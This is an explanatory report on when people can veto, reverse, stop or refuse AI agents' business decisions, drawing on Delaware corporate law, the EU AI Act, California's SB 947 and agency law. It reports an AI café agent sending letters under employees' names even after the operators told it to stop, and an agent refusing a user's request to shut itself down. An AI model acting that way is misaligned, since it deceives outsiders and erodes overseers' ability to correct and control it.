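# Human override rights over AI agents' decisions and the duties of corporate officers

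## Companies in which an AI system decides and people carry it out

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as comparing prices, sending emails or placing orders. Some companies now let agents make business decisions that people then carry out. Suppose a maker of bicycle frames uses an agent to compare bids for steel tubing, pick a supplier and fill in the contract. The chief operating officer signs it, and an accounts clerk pays the deposit. The company owes the money because an officer signed the contract, even though no person chose the supplier.

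Someone who has to carry out an AI agent's decision may think it is wrong. An officer may have heard that the supplier is close to bankruptcy, or a clerk may notice that the bank details look odd. Can they refuse, and can anyone cancel the deal once it is signed? The opposite problem is that an officer who answers for the company's affairs may sign whatever the agent puts forward. Both problems depend on who holds power in a company and what the law expects of them.

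### Who holds power in a company

Shareholders provide the capital, elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers, but they do not run the business. Under the corporation statute of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive, who run the company from day to day and hire and instruct employees. Other countries divide these roles differently. A German stock corporation, for example, has one board that manages the company and another that appoints and supervises the managers.

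An AI agent has no seat in this order. Delaware's statute requires every director to be a natural person, and the purchasing agent can place orders only because the board or an officer lets it. (A 2026 draft bill in Delaware, not yet law in early December, would create a type of company that an AI agent manages.)

Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties because they look after other people's money. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay attention before they act. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found a breach where directors had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without reading the terms. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. An officer who steers a company contract to a brother-in-law's firm breaches this duty.

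Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, the duty of oversight has required Delaware directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious risks and to respond to its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against the directors of an ice-cream maker whose board had no routine for monitoring food safety before a fatal listeria outbreak. Delaware courts treat such a failure as disloyalty, reasoning that a director who never tries to find out what is going on is not acting in good faith. A 2023 ruling on McDonald's extended the duty to officers within their own areas of responsibility.

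The business judgment rule limits directors' liability under these duties. It presumes that directors who made a business decision were properly informed, acted in good faith and had no personal stake. If a board studies the market and opens a factory that then fails, the directors are not liable merely because the factory was a mistake. But the rule protects only decisions, and in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984) the Delaware Supreme Court held that it does not apply where directors have abdicated their functions, or have failed to act but never consciously decided not to. A considered choice to hand purchasing to an agent may well count as a decision. It is less clear that anyone exercised judgment over the tubing contract itself if the only person involved signed it unread.

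### When a recommendation becomes a decision

An AI decision is a choice by an AI system that takes effect, or that the company expects people to carry out, without a person deciding the matter again. If an agent picks a winning bid and the chief operating officer reads the bids, asks why the cheapest one lost and then signs the contract, the officer has made the decision on the agent's recommendation. If the officer signs forty such contracts a day without opening them, the agent has made the decisions, even though the signatures look the same.

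A company can go from having an officer decide on an AI system's proposals to having the system decide without anyone announcing the change. At first the officer checks every proposal, but after fifty sound ones checks only the large ones. Proposals are easy to produce, so their number grows, and after some months the human approval described in the company's procedures has become a formality. Whether a person still decides depends on whether someone with authority to say no has the information and time to choose differently, and actually considers doing so.

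Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real money and tools, opened a shop in San Francisco on 1 April 2026 and put an agent it calls Luna in charge, with a budget of $100,000 and a company card. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, according to Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet*, a Swedish news report. The agent had drafted an attendance policy but had stopped applying it. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the lab eventually asked the agent to search its memory for its own rules and then assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the agent first suggested a formal warning and then dismissal, and that people at the lab reviewed the proposal before carrying it out.

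People who could have rejected the proposal reviewed it first, so the headlines about an AI firing a human were wrong, or at least premature. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, said that the lab could have stepped in but saw no need because the dismissal was justified. It is harder to judge how thorough the review was. People had also raised the matter to begin with, so there was human influence both before and after the agent's answer.

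An AI system can make decisions too quickly for people to review each one. Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget* describes a system that Amazon tested in its warehouses, aiming to save up to 7 million working hours a year. The system moved workers between tasks every three minutes, so a manager could hardly weigh each reassignment. Several managers asked technicians to switch it off because it did not account for individual workers' strengths and weaknesses. Amazon said the complaints came from a few managers early in the trial and do not reflect how the system works today.

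### How far practice had gone by late 2026

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm is the fullest public example of people working under an AI agent. The lab signed the lease and handed the café to an agent named Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes the first two weeks, in which the agent advertised jobs, rejected applicants, hired two baristas and managed them through Slack. It also negotiated with suppliers and sold a customer 300 vouchers for free coffee. The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,700.

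The agent made many bad choices, and the staff had to deal with the results. It missed its main wholesaler's order deadline five times and paid for emergency deliveries, including one at five in the morning for which a barista had to come in on his day off. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. They displayed its stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. These decisions were fully the AI's because the orders went out before any person saw them, and by the time staff could object, they could only limit the damage.

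Some of the errors affected people who had never agreed to take part. The agent wrote to the alcohol licensing office under the name of an Andon Labs employee and, after the lab told it to stop, did so again under another employee's name. It also applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) objected to wasting suppliers' and officials' time and argued that the operators should check any outgoing action that affects other people. His proposal would leave the company's internal decisions to the agent.

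Humans at Andon Labs still make decisions about the company's legal obligations, though they leave ordering and much of hiring to AI. Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that the lab's shops and cafés have no human decision-makers, and its entry in Y Combinator's start-up directory, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". However, Andon Labs formally employs the staff at both sites and guarantees the San Francisco workers' pay. When it opened the San Francisco shop, the company wrote, "No one’s livelihood depends on an AI’s judgment alone." It also helps with complicated matters such as permits, and it kept the final say in the dismissal case.

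Lichtenberg also describes a trial in which *Fortune* staff tested another of the lab's agents. One staff member asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human, and it refused. The staff member was a user, not the operator, and the same agent had rightly turned down a request backed by a forged letter on hotel paper. The refusal is no evidence that Andon Labs could not have stopped the agent. It does show that a power to stop an agent is of little use unless the agent can identify who holds that power, or the holder can use it without the agent's cooperation.

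By November the café was still losing money. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days the AI model's fees matched or exceeded the takings (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*). Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese account and a weaker source, gives one reason. The agent had noticed unsold pastries in the summer and stopped ordering any fresh food, and a barista described lunchtime customers walking out. An ordinary owner would presumably have stepped in within a week. Andon Labs runs the café to expose failures, so its patience is poor evidence of how a business that needs the money would use its power to intervene.

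In July 2026 Skyfall AI, a start-up in San Francisco and Toronto, announced that it would pay up to $1 million for a small software company, have an AI run it and try to double its revenue within six months. People would sign the purchase documents, set up the initial AI systems, open bank accounts and file tax and regulatory papers, and the AI would do the rest. The plan left few employees to carry out the AI's decisions. The founders wanted an owner-run firm or one with at most five workers, who would receive a "generous departure package", according to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026).

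The system that Skyfall AI launched on 9 November leaves more to people than the July plan did. A network of agents called Steve, which Skyfall markets as the world's first AI chief executive, runs three small online businesses, while a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. According to Skyfall's launch statement, a "policy engine" checks each action before it runs against an ordered list of rules, considering the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers. The engine then lets the action run, lets it run and notifies the owner, holds it for the owner's approval, or blocks it. An owner might let the agents refund up to $30 without asking and require approval for anything larger. Refunds within the limit are then AI decisions, and larger ones are recommendations as long as the owner actually reads them.

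The launch statement gives too little attention to how the rules on the list can change. The owner set some of them and the system learnt others over time, and Steve can also change its own code and instructions. It did so after two of its agents kept passing a website update back and forth, partly because one lacked the access to do it. A coordinating agent now settles such disputes. Skyfall says every change must stay within the owner's limits, which would mean the owner still decides which matters need approval. But if a learnt rule could move a decision from "ask" to "run", the owner would lose the power to approve that decision without having given it up.

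Skyfall reported the financial results itself. One business more than doubled its monthly revenue. The company describes revenue at the second as stabilised, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, puts it 3% below its level at purchase. The third had been running on the system for only a week. Results from two firms over a little more than two months cannot show whether the owner's approvals helped or hindered.

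Meta's agent belongs in a different category because, as described, it supplies information and leaves every decision to Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that Zuckerberg was building the agent to help him run the company. TechTarget's *What CIOs need to know about Meta's proposed CEO AI agent* (2026) notes that the report relied on a single source and concerned an internal prototype. The agent finds and condenses information that would otherwise pass through several layers of staff. Zuckerberg could still come to rely on its summaries and decide without information they leave out, but no employee has to obey the agent.

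The older "AI chief executives" were closer to publicity exercises. The Chinese games company NetDragon gave the title to a program called Tang Yu in 2022, and the Polish drinks company Dictador gave it to a humanoid robot called Mika in the same year. The Business Times' *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?* dismisses both as probable stunts, and CafeF's *Startup thuê hẳn một CEO là AI* (2026), a Vietnamese article, says that human executives kept the major decisions. It also repeats NetDragon's claim that Tang Yu handled more than 300,000 approval requests in its first year. If nobody checked those, the program made many small decisions, even if its title was a stunt.

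### Two starting rules

A company that lets an AI agent make decisions needs a rule for what happens when someone objects to one. The rule can be override-by-default, where people may override any decision unless an exception applies, or binding-by-default, where people must carry out every decision unless an exception applies. Overriding here means preventing a decision from taking effect, undoing it afterwards, or shutting the system down.

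An emergency exception therefore has opposite effects under the two starting rules, and a proposal for one is unclear unless it says which rule applies. Suppose the frame maker's agent detects at two in the morning that a flood has closed the main steel mill, and it orders the last available tubing at double the price. The chief operating officer sees the order at six and wants to cancel it. Under override by default, the officer can normally cancel the agent's orders, but the exception removes that power in an emergency and the order stands. Under binding by default, the officer normally cannot cancel them, and the exception allows it.

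The value of a special rule for a suspected rogue AI, meaning a system that acts outside its authorised scope or against the instructions of those entitled to direct it, also depends on whether people may already override the AI's decisions. If they may, the rule adds something only by widening their powers, for instance by letting a clerk do what normally requires an officer. Where the AI's decisions are binding, such a rule may give people their only power to intervene.

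The starting rule also settles doubtful cases, which are likely to be common. At six in the morning the officer may not know whether the steel shortage is a true emergency or a rumour the agent picked up. If officers can override by default, the officer can cancel the order unless someone who wants it to stand shows that an exception applies. If the agent's decisions are binding by default, the order stands until the officer shows that an exception applies.

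Either rule must also name the people it covers. At the Stockholm café, Andon Labs could override the agent's decisions because it had kept the power to intervene, while the baristas could argue with the agent about the eggs and put them on a shelf.

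## Refusing, vetoing, reversing and stopping: how the powers differ

People who object to an AI decision may want to refuse to take part in it, block it, undo it or switch the system off. A company can grant one of these powers and withhold the rest.

| Power | Who holds it | When it acts | What it acts on | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Anyone asked to carry out the decision | Before or while people carry it out | That person's own part | The decision stands, and someone else may carry it out |
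| Veto | A person the company has named | Before the decision takes effect | One decision | Nothing happens unless the agent or a person decides again |
| Reversal | A person with authority over the matter, sometimes only with outsiders' consent | After the decision has taken effect | One decision and its effects | The company restores what it can |
| Stop | A person with access to the system's controls | At any time | The whole system | The system's other work halts too |

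Refusal is the only one of the four that is not an override, because it leaves the decision in force.

### Forty dismissals

At 9:00 an AI agent orders the dismissal of 40 staff, and the letters are to go out at noon. At 10:00 a manager notices that most of the 40 belong to a team that moved offices in the spring, and suspects that the agent treated a gap in the team's sales figures as poor performance.

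The manager may refuse to hand over the letters, though employment law determines whether an employee can do so without losing their job. The 40 dismissals still stand, and the agent can pass the letters to another manager or email them itself. Refusal works like a veto only if the agent needs a person's help and everyone it can ask refuses.

A veto at 10:00 keeps all 40 people in their jobs, because the dismissals take effect only when the letters go out. The company still needs a rule for what the agent may do after a veto. If the agent may issue a new order at 10:05 with 39 names, the manager has to keep vetoing and will eventually miss an order while in a meeting. The company could have a person decide any vetoed matter, or let the agent repeat an order only when it has new information.

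After noon the manager can only try to reverse the dismissals, and may need other people's agreement. Under English law, for instance, an employer that has given notice generally cannot withdraw it unless the employee agrees. Some of the 40 may have accepted other jobs by then.

Stopping the agent at 10:00 might not save anyone, because the letters may already be in the email system, scheduled to go out at noon. Stopping it also halts its other work, such as preparing the payroll. The manager may not have a stop control. In Amazon's warehouse trial, managers had to ask technicians to turn the system off.

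The manager can veto only because the company waits three hours before sending the letters. If the agent had emailed them at 9:00, nobody could have used a veto at 10:00, even if the company's procedures granted one.

### The powers in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes decisions to promote or dismiss workers. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system may be high-risk if its output heavily influences how a company evaluates workers, even if a manager formally makes the decision.

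The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that repurposes an AI purchasing agent to choose which employees to dismiss may become both. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties.

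Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. That covers a dismissal list that singles out pregnant workers. An overseer could use the same controls against a list that would only make the company lose its best engineers, though that harm falls outside the aim. Paragraph 3 requires measures that fit the system's risks, autonomy and context, which the provider either builds in or identifies for the deployer to put in place.

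Under paragraph 4, the people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret the output correctly. In the dismissal case, the manager would need to know that the agent ranks people by sales and counts missing figures as zero. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not help much, since a manager can understand the bias and still approve 40 names because the last 30 lists were sound.

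Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Disregarding fits a recommendation, which has no effect until someone acts on it. Overriding seems to mean replacing the system's outcome with another, which is narrower than this report's use of the term. Reversal covers decisions that have already taken effect. However, the text refers to the system's output, and cancelling an entry in the agent's records does not undo a letter already sent. It is unclear whether the power to reverse must extend to such consequences, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

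The last item in paragraph 4 is the power to stop. Overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". Switching the system off may not be enough, because the designer has to decide what happens to unfinished tasks. In the dismissal case, a safe state would presumably mean holding back the letters due at noon.

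Article 14 reserves these powers for people whom the company has assigned to oversight. The clerk who addresses the envelopes has none of them, and neither does a manager who happens to see the list at 10:00, unless oversight is part of that manager's job. The article does not give people who carry out a decision the right to refuse.

### Formal and usable overrides

A company can have a formal override that nobody can use. An override is formal when a rule or job description gives someone the power. It is usable only if that person learns of the decision in time, understands it well enough to judge it, can reach the controls and can bear the consequences of using them.

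The European Commission's *Article 26* addresses part of this problem by requiring a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who needs the consent of three departments to cancel the dismissals lacks authority, and a manager with ten minutes to read 40 personnel files lacks support. But the deployer remains free to organise its own resources and activities, so it largely decides how many overseers there are and how much time they get.

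Some companies appear to do very little. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies Article 26. A chart may show who could cancel the dismissals, but not whether that person would hear about them before noon.

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, worry that the Act could encourage empty procedure. They argue that documents and audits may replace judgment, so that a board can prove it had an oversight process even though nobody questioned the system. This is a prediction, not a finding, but it is plausible because an inspector can check a training certificate far more easily than how well a manager thought about a decision.

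Neither article contains a rule on when an overseer must override. A manager with the training, the authority and a strong suspicion could let the letters go without personally breaching either article. The closest rule is a duty on the company. Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. That duty concerns the whole system, so one doubtful list may not trigger it.

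Neither article forbids an employer to punish an overseer for cancelling too many orders. A manager who risks dismissal with every veto arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires, but the wording does not settle the point.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Some older systems may be exempt for longer because, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes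 significantly.

The Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, does not amend Article 14 or Article 26. It softens the duty to teach staff about AI. Companies must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 separately requires overseers to be competent, which is a stricter demand.

### When a human has to decide

An override lets an AI system's decision take effect unless a person intervenes. If the system is set to send dismissal letters at noon and the manager who can veto them is on holiday, the letters still go out. Under a rule that a human must make the decision, nobody is dismissed until a person acts.

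Article 14 has a similar rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. A deployer may not act on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The AI Act has no such rule for dismissals, but the EU's data protection regulation restricts, with exceptions, decisions with legal effects that are based solely on automated processing.

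California moved partway towards a human-decision rule on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. He had vetoed an earlier bill of that name in 2025, calling its restrictions "overly broad" and objecting to notice duties that covered even harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The new law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires human review only for discipline and termination.

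GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the signed text, which forbids an employer to rely "solely" on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds that the employee was on protected leave, the employer cannot discipline or dismiss the employee on the basis of that output.

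A Californian employer that relied mainly on the agent could not send the 40 letters merely because nobody had objected by noon. When it tells the staff they are dismissed, it must also give each of them a written notice that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, so someone has to do both before the letters go out.

The law still does not require that person to make a fresh decision. A reviewer could confirm that the sales figures are right without asking whether poor sales justify dismissal. The kinds of evidence the law lists also suit a complaint about one employee better than a plan to cut 40 posts to save money. Unlike Article 26, the law does not require the reviewer to have any particular competence, training or authority. It forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights under it or help enforce it, but it is unclear whether that protects a reviewer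 who declines to corroborate.

The statute does not define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. An employer might therefore claim that the agent's list was only one influence among several. The statute partly addresses this by making the employer prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But that clause applies only once someone has shown that the system was used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". The signed text never defines "deactivation", a term from earlier drafts, so employers may dispute whether the clause covers ordinary dismissals.

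The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which would come to $20,000 if each of the 40 dismissals counted as one. Courts can also grant injunctions and punitive damages. Some earlier versions of the bill, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have let workers sue for damages themselves. The signed text leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

### Hard cases

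Suppose the agent shows the manager the 40 names and treats the list as final unless the manager objects within 60 seconds. The manager has a formal veto but only a second and a half per person, which is too little time to interpret the output, so the arrangement would probably fail Article 14's requirement of effective oversight. Failing to object within the minute would not count as corroboration in California either.

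The time limit is also pointless here, because nothing happens until noon. Sixty seconds might be plenty for a $30 refund, and it might be all the time available for an order at a price that is about to expire. A company setting such a limit should consider how long a person needs to judge the decision, how long remains before it takes effect, and what happens when time runs out. If a dismissal order lapses unless the manager approves it, a short limit may slow the company down, but nobody is dismissed by default.

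Another company might give the manager until noon but show only the 40 names, with the word "dismiss" beside each. The manager could not tell that the agent had counted missing sales figures as zero. This design is also hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to interpret the output, though not that they receive a full explanation. California's law is easier to satisfy, since a reviewer may corroborate the decision from personnel files without knowing why the agent picked anyone.

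A veto still has some value when the agent gives no reasons, because the manager may know things the agent may not, such as that the team moved offices or that a large order came in yesterday. But the manager cannot find a mistake in the agent's reasoning and, with no ground for objecting, will probably approve most lists.

People may hesitate to press a stop button when many others depend on the system. Suppose an agent buys all of a hospital's supplies, and a pharmacist sees that it is about to order ten times the usual amount of a blood thinner. If the only control is a button that stops the agent, pressing it would also stop the orders for oxygen and surgical gloves due in four hours, so the pharmacist may well leave it alone. A veto would block the one order and let the rest go through. If the fault turns out to be wider, stopping the agent may be right, but the hospital then needs a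 substitute, such as standing orders based on last week's quantities and staff who can phone the suppliers.

For high-risk systems, the "safe state" in Article 14 seems to call for this kind of preparation. The duty to suspend a risky system under Article 26 makes the preparation more urgent, because it has no stated exception for harm caused by the suspension. But an agent that only buys supplies may fall outside the high-risk categories. If it does, neither article obliges anyone to provide a substitute, and the hospital has to arrange one itself before it gives the pharmacist the stop button.

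## Whether a person told to carry out an AI decision may refuse

A company can dismiss an accounts clerk who refuses to pay a deposit or a manager who refuses to hand over dismissal letters, and can sometimes sue them for damages. A right to refuse protects a person from those consequences. Whether someone has that right depends on whose instruction the AI decision counts as and on why the person objects.

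### Whose instruction it is

In agency law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. An accounts clerk is the company's agent in this legal sense, which is separate from the software sense of "agent".

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the case law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under § 8.09, an agent must stay within the authority the principal has granted and follow all lawful instructions from the principal or persons the principal has designated.

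An AI system cannot be one of those persons, because the Restatement's comments treat a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, compares such a program to a typewriter or a fax machine. It cannot be a principal or an agent because it cannot hold rights or owe obligations. This reading carries some weight because DeMott led the drafting of the Restatement.

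When the frame maker's AI agent tells the clerk to pay the steel supplier, the clerk has a duty to pay only if the message is the company's own instruction, sent through the software by someone entitled to give it. The chief operating officer can easily meet this condition by announcing that clerks should pay whatever the AI agent approves. Nobody then has to review each payment, just as nobody has to review each line of a shift rota that a scheduling program prints. The rule lets the clerk ask who authorised the system to give the instruction, but it seldom gives the clerk grounds to refuse.

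Sometimes nobody has authorized the AI agent's decision. Suppose an officer may spend up to $100,000 on an order and uses the AI agent under that authority, and the agent orders tubing for $250,000. The officer could not have told a clerk to pay that much and cannot do so through software. A clerk who knows the limit must refuse to pay, because § 8.09 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency also confines employees to their authority.

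A clerk who doesn't know about the limit can rely on the AI agent's payment message if the company told clerks to follow such messages and this one looks like all the others. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces the rule that people act with actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act that way. If the sum is ten times the usual amount, or the bank details changed yesterday, the clerk should ask. Employees also have a duty under § 8.11 to pass on facts that the company would want to know, so the officer who has heard that the supplier is close to bankruptcy should not sign without saying so.

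An official-looking message is weak evidence that its sender has authority to give an order. DeMott describes *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), in which a railway company sold old railcars to a man whose email address used another firm's domain name. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and the railway sued the firm. The court held that the address alone was not reasonable grounds for believing he could commit the firm to the purchase. The railway was an outsider, but a clerk who receives a payment order from a company address has a similar problem. The Stockholm café's agent, for example, wrote to the licensing office under the names of people who had not written the messages.

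The company may owe the supplier money even if the clerk was right to refuse. According to DeMott, a program's malfunction leaves its user in the same position as the malfunction of any other tool, even if neither the user nor the designer foresaw it. The user cannot compare the program to an employee who went off on personal business. IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business* describes a similar ruling by a Canadian tribunal in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about a bereavement discount, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

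All of this assumes that people run the company and use the AI system as their tool. Delaware's draft law for companies managed by an AI agent separately addresses people who act at such a company's direction.

### Unlawful acts

Section 8.09 requires employees to follow only lawful instructions, and its comments also release them from instructions that would expose them to criminal, civil or administrative penalties. An employee with no duty to obey an instruction may still be dismissed for refusing it. Most American employees work "at will", meaning that the employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid.

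Courts have made exceptions to at-will employment since *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters* (1959), in which a California appeal court let a union employee sue after the union fired him for refusing to lie to a legislative committee. The exception's scope varies by state. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), the Texas Supreme Court let a deckhand sue who said he was fired for refusing to pump bilge water into the sea illegally, but it limited such claims to employees who can prove that refusing to commit a crime was the only reason they were fired. Delaware's whistleblower statute protects employees who refuse to help commit certain violations, chiefly of safety, environmental and accounting rules.

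California's Labor Code is broader and protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would break a state or federal law. From July 2027, a California personnel clerk could rely on it to refuse to send the 40 dismissal letters if the AI system had picked the names and no human reviewer had corroborated them. However, a California appeal court held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that a refusal is protected only if the activity would actually have broken the law.

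Employees have more trouble judging correctly whether a decision is illegal when an AI system made it. A clerk who sees 40 names may suspect that the system singled out pregnant workers but not have the data to check. New York and New Jersey protect an employee who refuses because of a reasonable belief that the activity is illegal. That standard suits AI decisions better than one that requires the employee to be right, since the person carrying out the decision can rarely check how the system reached it.

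### Dangerous acts

A federal workplace-safety regulation in the United States gives workers a narrow right to refuse dangerous tasks. An employer may not punish a worker who refuses a task in good faith if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury, there is too little time to call in an inspector, and the worker has, where possible, first asked the employer to fix the problem.

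The Supreme Court upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Two maintenance workers had refused to walk on a wire-mesh screen high above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and reprimanded them in writing. The same rule would protect a warehouse worker who refuses an AI system's order to clear a conveyor belt that is still running, because the test depends on the danger and not on who gave the order.

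The regulation protects workers who fear for their own safety. A hospital pharmacist who refuses to confirm an AI system's order for ten times the usual dose of a blood thinner would need another source of protection, because the danger is to the patient. Congress has given truck drivers a wider right. They may refuse to drive if driving would break a safety rule, or if they reasonably fear that the vehicle's condition could seriously injure them or the public. A driver may therefore refuse an instruction from dispatch software to keep driving past the legal limit on hours.

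Workers who refuse together often have more protection than one who refuses alone. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate seven machinists fired for walking out of a freezing workshop, and said it did not matter whether walking out was wise. The labour statute the Court applied does not cover supervisors, so the manager with the 40 letters could not use it.

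### Acts that breach a professional duty

Doctors, lawyers, accountants and engineers answer to a licensing body as well as an employer, and the two can demand opposite things. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a junior lawyer who breaks a rule on someone's orders has still broken it, unless the junior was following a supervising lawyer's reasonable answer to an arguable question. An AI system is not a lawyer, so a junior who follows its answer cannot use this exception unless a supervising lawyer has adopted that answer.

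A professional duty to refuse does not always come with job protection. In *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to let an in-house lawyer sue the company that had dismissed him after he objected to the sale of faulty kidney dialysis equipment. The court reasoned partly that his professional rules obliged him to report the danger whether or not he could sue. That reasoning is hard on the lawyer, who had to act and then bore all the consequences.

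Courts also distinguish a breach of professional duty from a difference of professional opinion. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor opposed testing a medicine on children because it contained a lot of saccharin. The New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code can sometimes support a claim for wrongful dismissal. She still lost, because other doctors could reasonably disagree with her and no rule forbade the research. A doctor who refused to follow an AI system's diagnosis only because she trusted her own would face the same difficulty.

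Lawmakers have avoided the conflict for some health insurance decisions by reserving them for clinicians. A California law in force since January 2025 forbids health plans from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity (whether the patient needs the treatment). Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide that. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the public insurance scheme for older Americans, similarly require a suitable health professional to review a denial based on medical necessity. Under 2024 guidance, a plan may not end a patient's rehabilitation care merely because an algorithm predicted the patient would be ready to leave by then.

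Under such a rule, an AI output cannot bind a clinician to deny care, so the clinician needs no right to refuse it. But the rule does not cover everyone who works on the decision. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary told its case managers to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, and that those who did not risked discipline. UnitedHealth said the tool did not make coverage decisions. Both accounts could be true, since a doctor may sign every denial while the staff who prepare the files have little choice about what goes into them.

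A clinician can also sign off on a decision without weighing it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process merely sped up payment for routine tests. If the figures are right, the doctors hardly used their sole legal power to decide.

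### Acts that merely seem unwise

An employee who thinks an instruction is lawful and safe but unwise generally has to follow it, because the company is entitled to make its own mistakes. German law gives employees a little more protection, since employers must weigh both sides' interests fairly when giving instructions. The Federal Labour Court ruled in 2017 that an employee need not follow an unfair instruction, even while waiting for a court to decide. But an instruction can be bad for the business without being unfair to the employee, and employees who wrongly refuse an instruction as unfair can still lose their jobs.

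Amazon's warehouse managers had objections of this last kind. In July 2026 *Business Insider* reported, based on internal documents and Slack messages, that managers at test sites had kept overriding the software that decides where workers go. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of that report, describes three connected programs. One plans staffing, another recommends moving workers between areas, and the third automatically records support staff's attendance. Managers complained that the software cut staff after a brief dip in parcels, took people away from urgent work and left packages circling the building.

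Shortly after Amazon first tested automatic enforcement of the software's choices, one manager asked the engineers to switch it off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to turn it off temporarily. The first manager had no legal right to demand this and succeeded only because the person with access to the controls was willing to help. Some managers wanted warehouse leaders to have their own off switch.

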